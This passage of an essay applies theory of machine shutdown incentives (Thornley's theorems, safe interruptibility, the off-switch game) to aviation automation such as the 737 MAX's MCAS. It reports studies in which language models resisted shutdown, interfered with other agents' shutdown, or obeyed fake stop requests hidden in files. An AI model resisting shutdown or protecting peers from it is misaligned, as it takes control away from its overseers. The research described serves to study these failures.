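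The MAX has larger engines than its predecessors, and they sit further forward, which made the nose too easy to raise at high angles of attack. Certification rules require the pull on the column to get heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that trims the nose down when a sensor measures a high angle of attack. Code7700, a website for professional pilots, describes MCAS as part of an older system that adjusts trim with speed, except that MCAS moves the stabiliser twice as fast.

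MCAS had to act in situations such as a steep, tightening turn, when the pilot is pulling back hard on the column. Pulling back would have triggered the switch in the column and stopped MCAS, so Boeing designed MCAS to keep trimming the nose down even when the pilot pulls back.

Pilots could stop MCAS in two ways. They could trim nose-up with the thumb switches, which interrupted MCAS, but it could start again a few seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading. They could also use a pair of cutout switches on the centre pedestal, which disabled the electric trim motor and left them to turn the trim wheel by hand. Boeing had not described MCAS in its pilot manuals.

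### Two crews on the same aircraft

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, and MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down. Fortune (2018) reported, from early flight-recorder data, that the pilots pulled on the column with up to 100 pounds of force and kept control of the aircraft for about ten minutes. On an earlier 737, a pull like this would have interrupted the trim. The crew did not use the cutout switches. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*).

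The night before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, used the cutoff switches and landed safely. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* credits the switches with preventing a similar disaster. But this did not help the next flight, because the captain reported only the faults that had appeared on his displays. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2019), he did not mention that the stabiliser had pushed the nose down or that he had used the switches. The official investigators thought this omission critical because it left the maintenance engineer unaware of how serious the fault was.

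KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, examines the designers' assumptions about how quickly a crew would recognise and respond to an erroneous MCAS activation. Certification tests for autopilots depend on similar assumptions about reaction time. These assumptions are more doubtful for MCAS, because the failure came with other alarms and the pilots' first reaction, pulling back on the control column, no longer stopped the trim.

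### Why cutting the trim did not save Ethiopian 302

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its crew had used the cutout switches. According to the timeline in AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*, the co-pilot called for them about two and a half minutes after take-off, and the captain agreed. The switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser when it next commanded nose-down trim.

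It had also stopped the stabiliser in a position that pushed the nose down. The captain asked the co-pilot to pull with him, and Aviation Safety Network puts the forces on the column at 80 to 110 pounds. The nose came up when both men pulled and dropped when only one did. They could now move the stabiliser only with the hand wheel, which air loads on the stabiliser made harder to turn as the aircraft flew faster. Pulling on the column added to the load. The crew never reduced the engines below 94 percent of their rated fan speed, according to AVweb, so the aircraft kept accelerating. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that both pilots strained at the wheel and said it was not working.

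About half a minute before the recording ended, the crew briefly trimmed the nose up twice with the electric trim, so one of them must have switched the motor back on. This also let MCAS move the stabiliser, and a few seconds later it trimmed the nose down again.

On earlier 737s the two pedestal switches had different functions, and one of them disabled automatic trim but left the pilots' thumb switches working. On the MAX, according to the encyclopedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, both switches removed all electric control of the stabiliser. With the older arrangement, the crew could in principle have shut off MCAS and still used the motor to bring the nose up. On the MAX, they couldn't shut off MCAS with the switches without also losing the motor.

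Accident investigators disagree about how much of this the crew could have avoided. The NTSB argued that if the pilots had countered MCAS properly with the thumb switches, the forces on the column would have stayed controllable, even after they cut off the trim. According to AINonline (2022), the NTSB criticised a draft of the Ethiopian report for not examining why the pilots had not done this, or whether they understood the effect of airspeed. In further comments (2023), it objected to several findings in the final version. The French investigator, the BEA, also said that too little use of electric trim and the captain's failure to reduce thrust together made the forces on both the column and the wheel unmanageable, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*.

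The NTSB is probably right about the mechanics, and Boeing's instructions after the Lion Air accident did tell crews to counter the nose-down trim electrically. But this made the cutoff hard to use, because the pilots had to restore the stabiliser before cutting the power, at low altitude and with several warnings going off. A crew that went straight for the switch, which is the sensible response to most runaway machinery, would leave the aircraft out of trim. The Nagoya co-pilot had the same problem when he disengaged his autopilots with the stabiliser already at its limit.

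### How designers come to remove an override

Boeing's engineers defeated the switch in the control column because they needed MCAS to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling up, and the switch would have let the pilot override the software by pulling up. MCAS had no reason of its own to defeat the switch.

The change had some justification. The system would have been useless if it could never operate in the conditions it was built for, and the engineers could point to the thumb and pedestal switches as other ways to stop it. But the change replaced an action that needs no diagnosis with one that does. On an older 737, a Lion Air pilot would have stopped the trim by pulling back on the control column to raise the nose. On the MAX, he had to recognise a fault in a system he had probably never heard of, or at least runaway trim, and then use the pedestal switches.

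The A300 lost a warning for a similar reason. During its development, a "whooler" sounded whenever the stabiliser was moving, whether a pilot or the autopilot was trimming. The British aviation authority asked for it to sound less in the last moments of automatic landings, but Airbus removed it for all flight with the autopilot in command. The Commission thought a continuous whooler would have alerted the crew at Nagoya that something was wrong, and that Airbus should have either kept it or replaced it.

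The A300 case is weaker evidence than the MAX case because the whooler was a warning, not an override, and because the regulator had asked for a change. In both cases, a safety feature interfered with normal operation, and people with good practical reasons removed more of it than turned out to be safe. The toaster comparison by Soares and colleagues concerns a conflict inside the machine, whereas the conflict on the MAX was between two design requirements, and people resolved it years before the aircraft carried passengers. Making a cutoff independent of the software does not protect it from this kind of pressure, so someone with the authority to change the design has to value the cutoff even when it makes the product work less well.

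### Opposition without a reason to oppose

Some writers on AI safety have called MCAS a small, real example of a system that was not corrigible. They argue that it did not respond to the pilots' actions and worked against them to reach its own target, whereas a car's cruise control disengages as soon as the driver touches the brake. Others have replied that MCAS was just a badly designed interface. They think the trouble comes from putting clever automation between people and a machine when the automation can be wrong without detecting its mistake. In their view, such automation should either do exactly what the user asks or be able to notice and correct a misunderstanding.

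The first argument is right about the behaviour, since software that resumes trimming whenever the pilots undo its work does not accept correction very well. It is much less convincing as a diagnosis. Soares and colleagues define corrigibility in terms of correction by programmers, not pilots, and people who make the argument admit that MCAS would have accepted new software without difficulty. MCAS also stopped when crews used the cutout switches, and it had no way to counteract them.

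A machine can oppose its operator without having an incentive to resist shutdown. The coffee-fetching robot has that incentive because it compares its prospects with and without a working off switch. The Nagoya autopilot made no such comparison, and it would have trimmed against a gust of wind in the same way as it trimmed against the co-pilot. When he disengaged it, the opposition ended at once, though its effect on the stabiliser remained. A machine with an incentive to resist shutdown would have had a reason to interfere with the disconnect itself, perhaps well before anyone tried to use it.

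The interface argument therefore fits MCAS better if "interface" covers more than displays and warnings. The Ethiopian crew had worked out that the trim was the problem and chosen the switches meant for it. A clearer display would not have made the wheel easier to turn. They also needed a stabiliser that MCAS could not move so far out of position, and a way to stop the software without losing the trim motor.

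The repair depends on which of the two diagnoses is right. If MCAS had resisted because of its objective, engineers would have needed to change the objective or remove its reason for resisting. Boeing instead limited what the software could do. The revised MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column.

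## What gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off

A machine has an incentive to avoid shutdown when three conditions hold together:

1. Its objective extends past the moment of shutdown.
2. Its model of the world implies that it will achieve less of that objective if it shuts down.
3. It can take some action that changes the chance of shutdown.

The coffee robot meets all three conditions. It has not yet delivered the coffee, it calculates that it would have no chance of doing so if switched off, and it can disable its switch. If it had already delivered the coffee, or could not affect the switch, it would gain nothing by resisting.

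In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) arrives at similar conditions by treating people's power to stop a machine as a veto. An early stop lowers the machine's expected success at any goal that takes time to reach. But Clark calls this an incentive only if the machine has some way to weaken the veto and would gain more than it loses by using it. Otherwise, the loss is merely "a regret". The argument also assumes a settled objective, one that the machine treats as known, as the coffee robot does.

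### Checking an autopilot against the conditions

A simple autopilot holding 10,000 feet calculates its servo commands from the size of the altitude error, how fast the error is changing and how long it has lasted. The pilots may want to stay at 10,000 feet for the next hour, but the calculation doesn't include future altitude, so no quantity in it would be lower if they were going to disconnect the autopilot in ten minutes.

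Some flight automation looks ahead, for example to plan a descent, and may have an objective that extends into the future. But its predictions normally assume that the aircraft will follow the plan, so they don't represent a disconnect as something that could make the outcome worse.

The third condition is less clear-cut. An autopilot cannot reach the button, the wiring or the clutch, but its servo movements give it some influence over its own shutdown, since pilots are quicker to disconnect an autopilot that flies roughly or turns the wrong way. However, nothing in its computation links the aircraft's motion to the pilot's decision to disconnect, or assigns a value to staying engaged. A conventional autopilot therefore has no incentive to resist being disconnected, although a controller that learned from experience might learn how its flying affects the chance of a disconnect.

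In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, in similar terms. MuZero almost certainly doesn't know that people could shut it down, and it couldn't stop them. Whether it shuts down therefore depends only on what people want. The same was true of MCAS, even though it counteracted the pilots' inputs.

### Thornley's theorem

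Thornley then asks what happens when a machine does know about its shutdown button and can interfere with it. The machine can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose it puts the chance of a press at 10 percent if it does nothing, 2 percent if it tries to prevent one, and 90 percent if it tries to cause one. In this setting, its choice changes only these chances. Interfering uses no resources, and what follows a press is the same whichever option the machine chooses, as is what follows if there is no press.

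The theorem is that a machine that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and a machine that prefers the outcome with the button pressed will reliably try to cause it. "Prefers" need not refer to a feeling, since Thornley only requires that the machine act as if it had preferences. The proof uses six assumptions, where a prospect means a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities:

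1. The machine's preference between two prospects does not depend on which other options it has.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it predicts will follow.
3. It does not care about tampering as such, so two histories that differ only in whether it tampered with the button are equally good.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind moving probability from one to the other.
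5. If it likes a first prospect at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
6. It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of getting that one instead of the other.

With the invented numbers, the machine's three options give a 90, 98 or 10 percent chance that the button stays unpressed. The machine has no preference about tampering as such, so it values the unpressed outcome equally whether or not it interfered. The options therefore differ only in these chances, and a machine that prefers the unpressed outcome chooses the one with the 98 percent chance.

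Unlike the coffee calculation, this proof doesn't require the machine to maximise expected utility. But it does require the machine to have a preference about the button, and Thornley's second theorem shows why it is difficult to build a useful machine without any such preference. He imagines a machine that discovers facts and can have a short or a long life, finding between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. If it is exactly indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three, it must prefer a long life with four facts to a short one with three. It can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one.

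This second result depends on completeness, the assumption that for any two prospects the machine either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Without completeness, the machine could treat a short life and a long life as incomparable, and adding a fact to one of them might not make it prefer either.

A third theorem covers cases where a machine must give something up to interfere with its shutdown. If the fact-finding machine is patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 at the next step, it will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would deprive it of those 101. More patient machines will give up more. Patience helps make a machine useful, so designers can't rely on such sacrifices to deter interference.

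Thornley offers these results as a guide for designers, who must make sure that a machine violates at least one of the assumptions. He doubts that a machine unable to think one step ahead could be useful. An autopilot is useful even though it does not think ahead about its disconnect button, because the pilots do the thinking.

The assumption that the machine is indifferent to tampering is the more obvious one to challenge. Designers could train a machine to dislike interfering with its button. Thornley worries that it might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training, or that its aversion might fail when the stakes were much higher than in training. Designers cannot yet rule out either possibility by inspecting the trained network.

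### Whether a machine would still resist after a request

Thorstad accepts Thornley's proof but doubts that it applies to a machine that people have asked to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it. Once Thorstad asks him to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it, and does. A machine could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked.

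A request can change the machine's choice in two ways. First, as in the off-switch game, the request is evidence that continuing may end badly. Second, a machine that cares about respecting people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying a request and getting around it, which violates the assumption about tampering.

Thorstad argues that the theorem leads to a catastrophe only with further premises about what the machine believes and values. The machine would have to badly misunderstand people's wishes, or care little about them, even after an emphatic warning. A catastrophe would also set back many of the goals it might have. Thornley argues that it is hard to build a machine that always does what people want, but Thorstad thinks this is much weaker than the premise needed. He points out that his dog does not always do what he wants either, but is no danger to him.

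The objection works against treating the theorem as a forecast of catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about the off button. In Thorstad's version of the problem, the person makes a request before the machine chooses whether to interfere. But a machine that obeys requests and would rather not receive them has a reason to act earlier to prevent them.

Concern for human welfare would not necessarily prevent this either. Clark argues that a machine with a correctly specified welfare goal would have no reason to destroy the people it serves, but could still make them less likely to use their veto, perhaps without hurting anyone. The protection Thorstad describes therefore depends on the machine respecting people's decisions, which is narrower than benevolence. Clark admits that his argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, so it does not predict what a particular machine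 will do.

Thornley's preferred solution is to drop completeness, but Thorstad objects that this reduces performance. He discusses Cullen, Thornley and others (2026), who trained programs to have preferences only between lives of equal length. The programs collect coins on a small grid, where moving onto a special square extends the game. If a game lasts two steps, or five with the extension, an ordinary learner extends it to collect more coins. The specially trained program chooses at random between the two lengths, then collects as many coins as it can in the time it has. It has no reason to prolong its life, but it passes up the extension about half the time, however many coins are available. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax, and thinks designers should establish how common resistance to shutdown is before accepting the loss.

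### How training can create the incentive

Training can give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody programs one in. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. As *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out, such a program receives less reward when somebody cuts a trial short. It may then learn to avoid whatever tends to lead to interruptions.

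Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Roughly, a learning program is safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent it from learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong proved that one standard learning method, Q-learning, already has this property. ATclosely related method, Sarsa, doesn't, but is easy to modify so that it does.

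In an invented example, a controller in training chooses between a steep approach to the runway and a shallow one. It earns a reward of 10 for completing a steep approach, which saves time and fuel, and 6 for a shallow one. Pilots disconnect it on half the steep approaches and climb away, which earns it 0. They never disconnect it on the shallow ones. The training log records the climb as if the controller had chosen it.

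Sarsa and Q-learning both estimate the reward that follows each action, and they update the estimate for starting a steep approach using the estimated reward for an action at the next step. Sarsa uses the action that actually came next. Half the time the controller completed the approach for a reward of 10, and half the time the pilot climbed away for a reward of 0, so Sarsa's estimate settles at 5. Q-learning uses the best available action, which is to complete the approach, whether or not that happened, so its estimate is 10.

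| Learning method | Estimate for steep | Estimate for shallow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 6 | Steep |
| Sarsa | 5 | 6 | Shallow |
| Q-learning, if the log treats a disconnect as bad luck after "continue" | 5 | 6 | Shallow |

The Sarsa controller flies shallow approaches, which may be what the pilots want, but it has learned only which choices lead to fewer disconnects, not why the pilots disconnect. It would also favour a behaviour that slowed the pilots' reactions without making the approach safer, because that would raise the same average. The controller needs no representation of a pilot or a button, because the number 5 already includes the loss from a disconnect. Learned estimates can therefore serve as the "model" in the second condition. The modified version of Sarsa removes this effect by using the action the controller would have chosen next instead of the pilot's.

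Q-learning ignores the disconnects, so it keeps choosing the steep approach however often the pilots reject it. This gives the autopilot no incentive to avoid being disconnected, but it also discards whatever the pilots knew about steep approaches, information that the off-switch game keeps.

The protection also depends on how engineers record an interruption. In the last row of the table, the log records that the controller chose to continue and then received a reward of 0. Q-learning therefore averages 10 and 0 for continuing, as it would if engine failures had ended half the approaches, and it also learns to avoid steep approaches.

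Another difficulty is that if pilots disconnect on every steep approach, the controller never learns what completing one is worth. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by making an interruption take effect only with a certain probability. This probability leaves the program room to explore and rises towards certainty as training continues. The system therefore has to ignore some presses of the stop button early on, which engineers could accept in a simulator but not with passengers on board. *Enter the Matrix* instead proposes feeding the program simulated surroundings and rewards after an interruption, so that it goes on learning as if nobody had stopped it.

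### What carries over to situations outside training

Most concern about shutdown involves systems that receive a stop request unlike anything in their training. Thorstad examines an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), who assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that would have led it to perform perfectly in training. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or continue to other states, at least one of which it can keep revisiting. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the rewards for being off and for the state it can revisit produces a function that favours staying on, provided the agent cares enough about later rewards. With many such states, the functions that favour staying on greatly outnumber those that favour shutdown.

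The weak point is the assumption of equal likelihood. Thorstad gives the example of a person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. They could do many things with it, including steal it, but if they have learned not to steal, they will probably walk away. Training likewise teaches modern AI systems general patterns that they apply to unfamiliar cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues on the share of possible reward functions that favour staying on. Knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has.

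Thorstad is right about the odds, but his point can also support the opposite conclusion. If a system learns general patterns, thousands of training tasks that reward persistence may teach it to persist when somebody asks it to stop. Researchers have to test trained systems to find out which pattern they follow.

### Experiments on language models

Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, working as agents that can run commands on a computer. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Without an instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of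 runs.

An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs. Its rate dropped to 2 percent only when they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else.

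These models had a task that the shutdown would interrupt, so the results fit the coffee argument. They also fit a more ordinary explanation: the models had two conflicting instructions and gave priority to the wrong one. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this second explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), a response to an earlier report of the work by Palisade Research. Thorstad recounts that when they clarified the instructions by telling three leading models exactly what to do to shut down, the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the purpose was to wipe them and install a more capable replacement.

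This last result is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, since a model with such a drive should have more reason to resist permanent deletion. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not rule out self-preservation, but they think the test's results have too many other explanations to be good evidence for it. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the models' choice, and that most of the thirteen showed little resistance. He is right that this is weak evidence of a catastrophic tendency. But it is still a problem for an operator if stopping a machine takes carefully worded instructions, because people in an emergency may not find the right words.

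### Shutting down another agent

In September 2026 Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller and colleagues published a study of whether AI agents would interfere with another agent's shutdown. Financial Express reports that across 17 models they interfered in 38.3 percent of the runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs. The rate rose when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. An explicit instruction not to interfere reduced the rate, but not to zero. The experiments took place in controlled environments and do not establish that a deployed system would resist a real shutdown.

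Shutdown did not threaten any assigned task. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German trade report that draws on the news site Golem.de, the researchers only asked the agents to explore their surroundings, to rule out that an agent was protecting unfinished work. When they gave the agents a job unrelated to the shutdown, interference almost stopped. It also fell considerably when the shutdown looked routine, and it fell when the agent to be shut down was a stranger.

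The coffee argument doesn't predict this pattern. It implies that a robot with a job has more reason to object to a shutdown than one with nothing to do, but here an unrelated job nearly eliminated the interference. The models may have brought an objective of their own, such as keeping a partner running, which would satisfy the three conditions without any assigned task. They may also have imitated the way people in stories and conversations treat a colleague in danger. Both explanations fit the sensitivity to strangers.

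Before this study, Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) had reported in April on similar experiments by computer scientists at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, who called the behaviour "peer preservation". Because two groups found the behaviour, it is less likely to be an accident of one test environment, although neither result establishes its cause.

### Stop requests in ordinary work

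Experiments built around a shutdown may exaggerate resistance, because the shutdown is the most interesting thing in them. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) instead inserted stop requests into recordings of ordinary programming work. They tested seven newer models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, making 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their authorised operator.

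Resistance was much rarer than in the experiments on mathematics problems. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of coding problems, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 percent on sessions with real developers. These figures include cases where a model postponed the stop or kept working, so they measure disobedience more than attempts to defeat a switch. The researchers did not execute the models' commands in the first two sets of tests.

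The rates rose considerably when the models had no way to check who was asking. The researchers also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read during their work, where the correct response was to ignore them. On Terminal-Bench 2, they found:

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Fake requests obeyed, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
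| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to verify requests, a model that stops readily for its operator tends to stop for anybody. Gemini rarely refused a genuine request but obeyed most fake ones, while Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests and almost a quarter of the genuine ones. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable suspicion. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason the models gave for not stopping was doubt about the request, which accounted for 38.6 percent of failures.

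Suspicion does not explain all the failures, since 60.8 percent of those in the developer sessions came after a model had checked the signature and received confirmation. In about a quarter of all failures in those sessions, the stated reason was that the task came first. In one test, Kimi confirmed that the request was genuine but asked to postpone the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its work. This is close to the coffee robot's reasoning, although Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. They also counted as failures some replies in which a model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

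### Robots that interpret the word "stop"

All the stop requests in *ShutdownMod* reached the model as text, and the model had to decide how to respond. A physical robot can work the same way. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) studies robots in which a language model receives a transcript of nearby speech and selects the robot's movements. When somebody shouts at a warehouse arm to stop, the shout goes to the model instead of cutting the arm's power, and the model assesses whether there is a real danger before halting the arm.

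The paper is about false alarms, not machines that resist being switched off. A stranger can stop work in the warehouse by calling out a short safety warning, even though the model has made no mistake. Filtering out words such as "stop" would prevent this, but the robot would then also ignore a worker in real danger. A power switch on the robot arm would not depend on the model's judgement in either case. An autopilot's disconnect button also needs no signature check, since only somebody in the cockpit can press it.

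## The off-switch game and the conditions it needs

In the off-switch game, a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working because it is unsure what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human cannot write down her utility function correctly, so the robot can learn more about what she wants from what she does with the switch. The game consists of one decision and is a simplified model of situations where many people and machines interact repeatedly.

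### Three moves and their payoffs

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot knows only how probable each value of U is. It moves first, and can act at once (for example by disabling the switch), tell her its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off counts as 0, and the robot always receives the same payoff as the human:

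| Robot's move | If she would switch it off | If she would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot is flying an aircraft and considers a manoeuvre that takes a short cut through rough air. If the pilot mainly wants to arrive early, the manoeuvre is worth +10 to her. If she mainly wants to spare a sick passenger the turbulence, it is worth −30. The robot gives the first possibility a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. (The numbers are invented.)

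Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and switching off has an expected utility of 0. If the robot waits and the pilot always chooses correctly, she allows the manoeuvre when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −30. Waiting then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot's incentive to wait, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call delta (Δ), is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. Here it is 8 − 2 = 6. In symbols, if π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when it is worth U, and E stands for the expected value, then

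Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

The incentive depends on the link between her decision and U. If something pressed the switch at random one time in ten, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the robot would do better to act. A random press is unrelated to U, so the robot has the same reason to guard against it that the coffee robot had to guard against people.

### Why waiting pays when the human chooses well

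The first theorem assumes a rational human, meaning one who lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Then Δ is never negative, so the robot never loses by waiting. If the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, Δ is greater than 0 and waiting is better than any other move.

The proof compares the robot's payoffs for each value of U. A robot that waits for a rational human gets U if U is positive and 0 otherwise. Compared with acting, it gains nothing when U is positive and avoids a loss of −U when U is negative, so its average gain is Pr(U<0) × E[−U | U<0], the probability that the action is bad multiplied by the average harm if it is. Compared with switching itself off, it gains U when U is positive and nothing when U is negative, so its average gain is Pr(U>0) × E[U | U>0].

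Since Δ compares waiting with the better of the two alternatives, it equals the smaller gain:

Δ = min{ Pr(U>0) × E[U | U>0], Pr(U<0) × E[−U | U<0] }.

Neither quantity can be negative, and both are positive if U could be either positive or negative. For the manoeuvre they are 8 and 6, so Δ is 6, which is the expected harm that the pilot prevents.

The proof holds no matter how confident the robot is. If it gives the manoeuvre a 0.99 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.01 chance of −30, acting is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 9.9. Waiting is still better, but Δ has dropped from 6 to 0.3.

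A robot that is certain of its objective has no incentive to wait for the pilot. If it is certain the manoeuvre is worth +10, it gets 10 by acting and 10 by waiting for a perfect pilot. If she might mistakenly stop it even once in a million flights, acting is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that a robot that is certain of U does best by waiting only if the human is perfectly rational.

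### When the human makes mistakes

Real pilots make mistakes, so suppose the pilot makes the wrong choice with probability e, regardless of U. She then allows a good manoeuvre with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 6e, or 8 − 14e. Acting is worth 2, so waiting is better only when e is below 6/14, about 0.43. The robot should therefore wait even for a pilot whose choices are only slightly better than chance.

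With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.2e and acting is worth 9.6. The limit on e drops to about 0.03, so a pilot who is right 95 percent of the time is no longer worth consulting.

The limit marks the point at which her objection would change the robot's estimate enough to make the manoeuvre look bad, and the robot in the game defers to her only when that happens. Suppose she errs 10 percent of the time. With the original probabilities, her objection raises the chance that the manoeuvre is worth −30 from 20 percent to 69 percent. Its expected utility drops from 2 to about −18, so the robot would choose to stop anyway. If the robot started out 99 percent confident that the manoeuvre was good, the same objection would raise the chance of −30 only to about 8 percent. The manoeuvre would still have an expected utility of nearly 7, and the most likely explanation for her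 objection would be that she had made a mistake.

The two kinds of mistake need not be equally common. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) calculate the value of waiting for a human's decision, whatever the robot believes, with separate error rates for good and bad cases. In the manoeuvre example, a pilot who never lets a bad manoeuvre through can wrongly stop almost three quarters of the good ones and still be worth waiting for. If the robot is 99 percent confident in the manoeuvre, she can wrongly stop only about 3 percent of the good ones before the robot does better by acting without consulting her.

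### The second theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second theorem separates what the human's decision adds from what it costs. It assumes that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². Then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

In the first term, π′(U) is the slope of π, or how quickly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value to her. This term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her choices follow U closely. In the second term, C is a correction, where she overrules what the robot would have done on its best guess. This term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections came at random. Waiting is best when the first term is larger.

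The proof starts from the value of waiting, which is the average of π(U) × U. This equals μ times the average of π(U), plus the covariance of π(U) and U, which measures how much they rise and fall together. The average of π(U) is the probability that she allows the action. If μ is positive, the alternative to waiting is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves the covariance minus μ times the probability that she stops the action. If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, so the difference is the covariance minus |μ| times the probability that she allows the action. For a normal distribution, the covariance equals σ² × E[π′(U)].

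The manoeuvre has only two possible values, so its distribution isn't normal, but everything except the last step still applies:

| Pilot's error rate | Covariance | Cost of corrections | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.40 | 0.40 | 6.00 |
| 0.10 | 5.12 | 0.52 | 4.60 |
| 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

At an error rate of 0.5, her decision is unrelated to U, so the robot learns nothing from it and loses half the value of acting.

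People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a human of this kind. One such pilot allows the +10 manoeuvre 73 percent of the time and the −30 manoeuvre 5 percent. With the original probabilities, waiting for her is worth about 5.6, well above the 2 for acting. If the autopilot is 99 percent confident that the manoeuvre is worth +10, waiting is worth about 7.2, well below the 9.6 for acting.

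### Who is pressing the switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a robot should always wait. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler could not recognise a driving fault or respond sensibly to one. They think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They add that this does not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the person's judgement is what matters.

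Something close to this problem occurred on Aeroflot flight 593, where the autopilot released the ailerons to the captain's son just as it would have released them to any pilot. A robot in the off-switch game that knew who was in the seat would have had good reason to keep control of them.

The robot can also wrongly bypass a competent human, because e is the robot's estimate of the human's error rate. If a pilot is right 99 times in 100 but the robot puts her error rate at 10 percent, it will act without her when it is 99 percent confident in the manoeuvre. She cannot correct the estimate by pressing the switch, because the robot has already bypassed it. The theorem therefore requires the robot to judge people accurately, as well as people to choose well.

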